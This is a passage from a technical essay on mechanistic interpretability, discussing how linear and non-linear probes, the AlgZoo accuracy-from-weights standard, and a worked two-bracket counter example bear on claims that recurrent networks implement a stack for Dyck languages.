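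The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on completing a sentence with the right person's name. Non-linear maps gave near-perfect agreement between the networks and an algorithm for the task, even when the networks had random weights and couldn't do the task. With linear maps, agreement more closely tracked the networks' actual ability. The non-linear map also failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data.

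These results suggest two remedies: restricting the map and testing it on new cases. For brackets, the new cases should be unfamiliar combinations of type and position, because a map may be unable to learn the direction for a type it has never seen. Neither remedy is complete. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link unrelated features, making a subject's gender, for example, appear to control whether a verb is singular or plural. Restricting the map too much causes the opposite error of missing a real feature. The smallest GRUs of Csordás and colleagues stored order by scale, and linear swaps missed it completely.

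The theorem assumes that the state preserves the whole input, so a researcher can also check how much a trained network forgets about closed brackets. The theorem doesn't cover the hand-built slot network, whose state is exactly the same after `()(` and `[](`. The more a trained network forgets, the less a flexible map can do by recomputing the stack from the input string. The map could still convert an arbitrary numbering of the stacks into slots, so the researcher would have to restrict the map as well.

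### Explaining the errors too

The Alignment Research Center sets a stricter standard with AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks. It counts an explanation as good only if researchers can use it to estimate a network's accuracy from the weights, without running the network on examples. The estimate has to account for the network's errors as well as its successes.

They met this standard for a recurrent network with 10 parameters that picks out the second-largest of two numbers. From the weights, they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. A larger network, with 432 parameters, finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden units compute and used the idea to hand-build a 22-unit network that reaches 99%, but they couldn't derive the trained network's accuracy. A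 reader of their post later found a formula that explained 99.2% of the variation in four of the units, and still called the result far from a complete explanation.

By this standard, "it has a stack" does not adequately explain the fast-slow model, because a perfect five-bracket stack would be right every time, while the model scores about 80% on its longest test strings. A full derivation from 1.41 million weights is out of reach if 432 are too many. More realistically, a description of the model's memory should predict which brackets it gets wrong on new strings.

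### A counter with room for two brackets

Imagine a network for Dyck-(30, 5) that stores the depth exactly but has room for only two bracket types. When a bracket opens, the old top moves to second place and the old second disappears. When a bracket closes, the second moves up and leaves an empty place behind it. (A network that always had the correct top two would have to store the whole stack, because each pop brings the third bracket into second place.)

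| Symbol read | True stack, top last | Stored depth | Stored types, top first | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 1 | `(` | `)` |
| `[` | `([` | 2 | `[` `(` | `]` |
| `{` | `([{` | 3 | `{` `[` | `}` |
| `}` | `([` | 2 | `[` | `]` |
| `]` | `(` | 1 | none | a guess |
| `)` | empty | 0 | none | star |

Under this description, the network loses a bracket as soon as two others are open above it. It would get about 81% of answers right on long random strings that open and close brackets with equal probability within the depth limit. It would score 71% on a 5-regular run with no initial brackets, and 100% on a 1-regular run of any length, because only one bracket is ever open above the retained one. The fast-slow model scores about 80% on 1-regular runs, so it must fail in some other way.

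The correlation claim holds for depth. A PCA plot of the 5-regular run could show a path ordered by depth even though the network guesses at three of every ten positions. A probe could decode the depth of any string, and the top two bracket types after a series of opening brackets, but probes for stack positions three to five would do no better than chance.

The network also uses what it stores. If a researcher changed the stored `[` to `<` after the network had read `([{`, the network would output `>` once the curly bracket closed. Deleting the stored depth would stop it from detecting an empty stack. A researcher who tried only these edits could easily conclude that the network had a complete stack.

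This network's push and pop work for all 30 types and at every depth, but only on the two newest brackets. It therefore has a two-bracket stack and a separate counter, which is not enough for Dyck-(30, 5). Every physical stack has a size limit, so the limit alone doesn't disqualify this one. Wiles and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary computers. A machine with four gigabytes of memory is strictly a finite automaton, but it is more useful to think of it as a Turing machine with limited memory. The hand-built network with five slots also loses its oldest bracket when a sixth one opens. A claim that a network has a stack should therefore state how many brackets the stack can hold. The string `([{}])` distinguishes the two networks, because the five-slot network closes the first bracket correctly and the two-bracket network does so only by chance.
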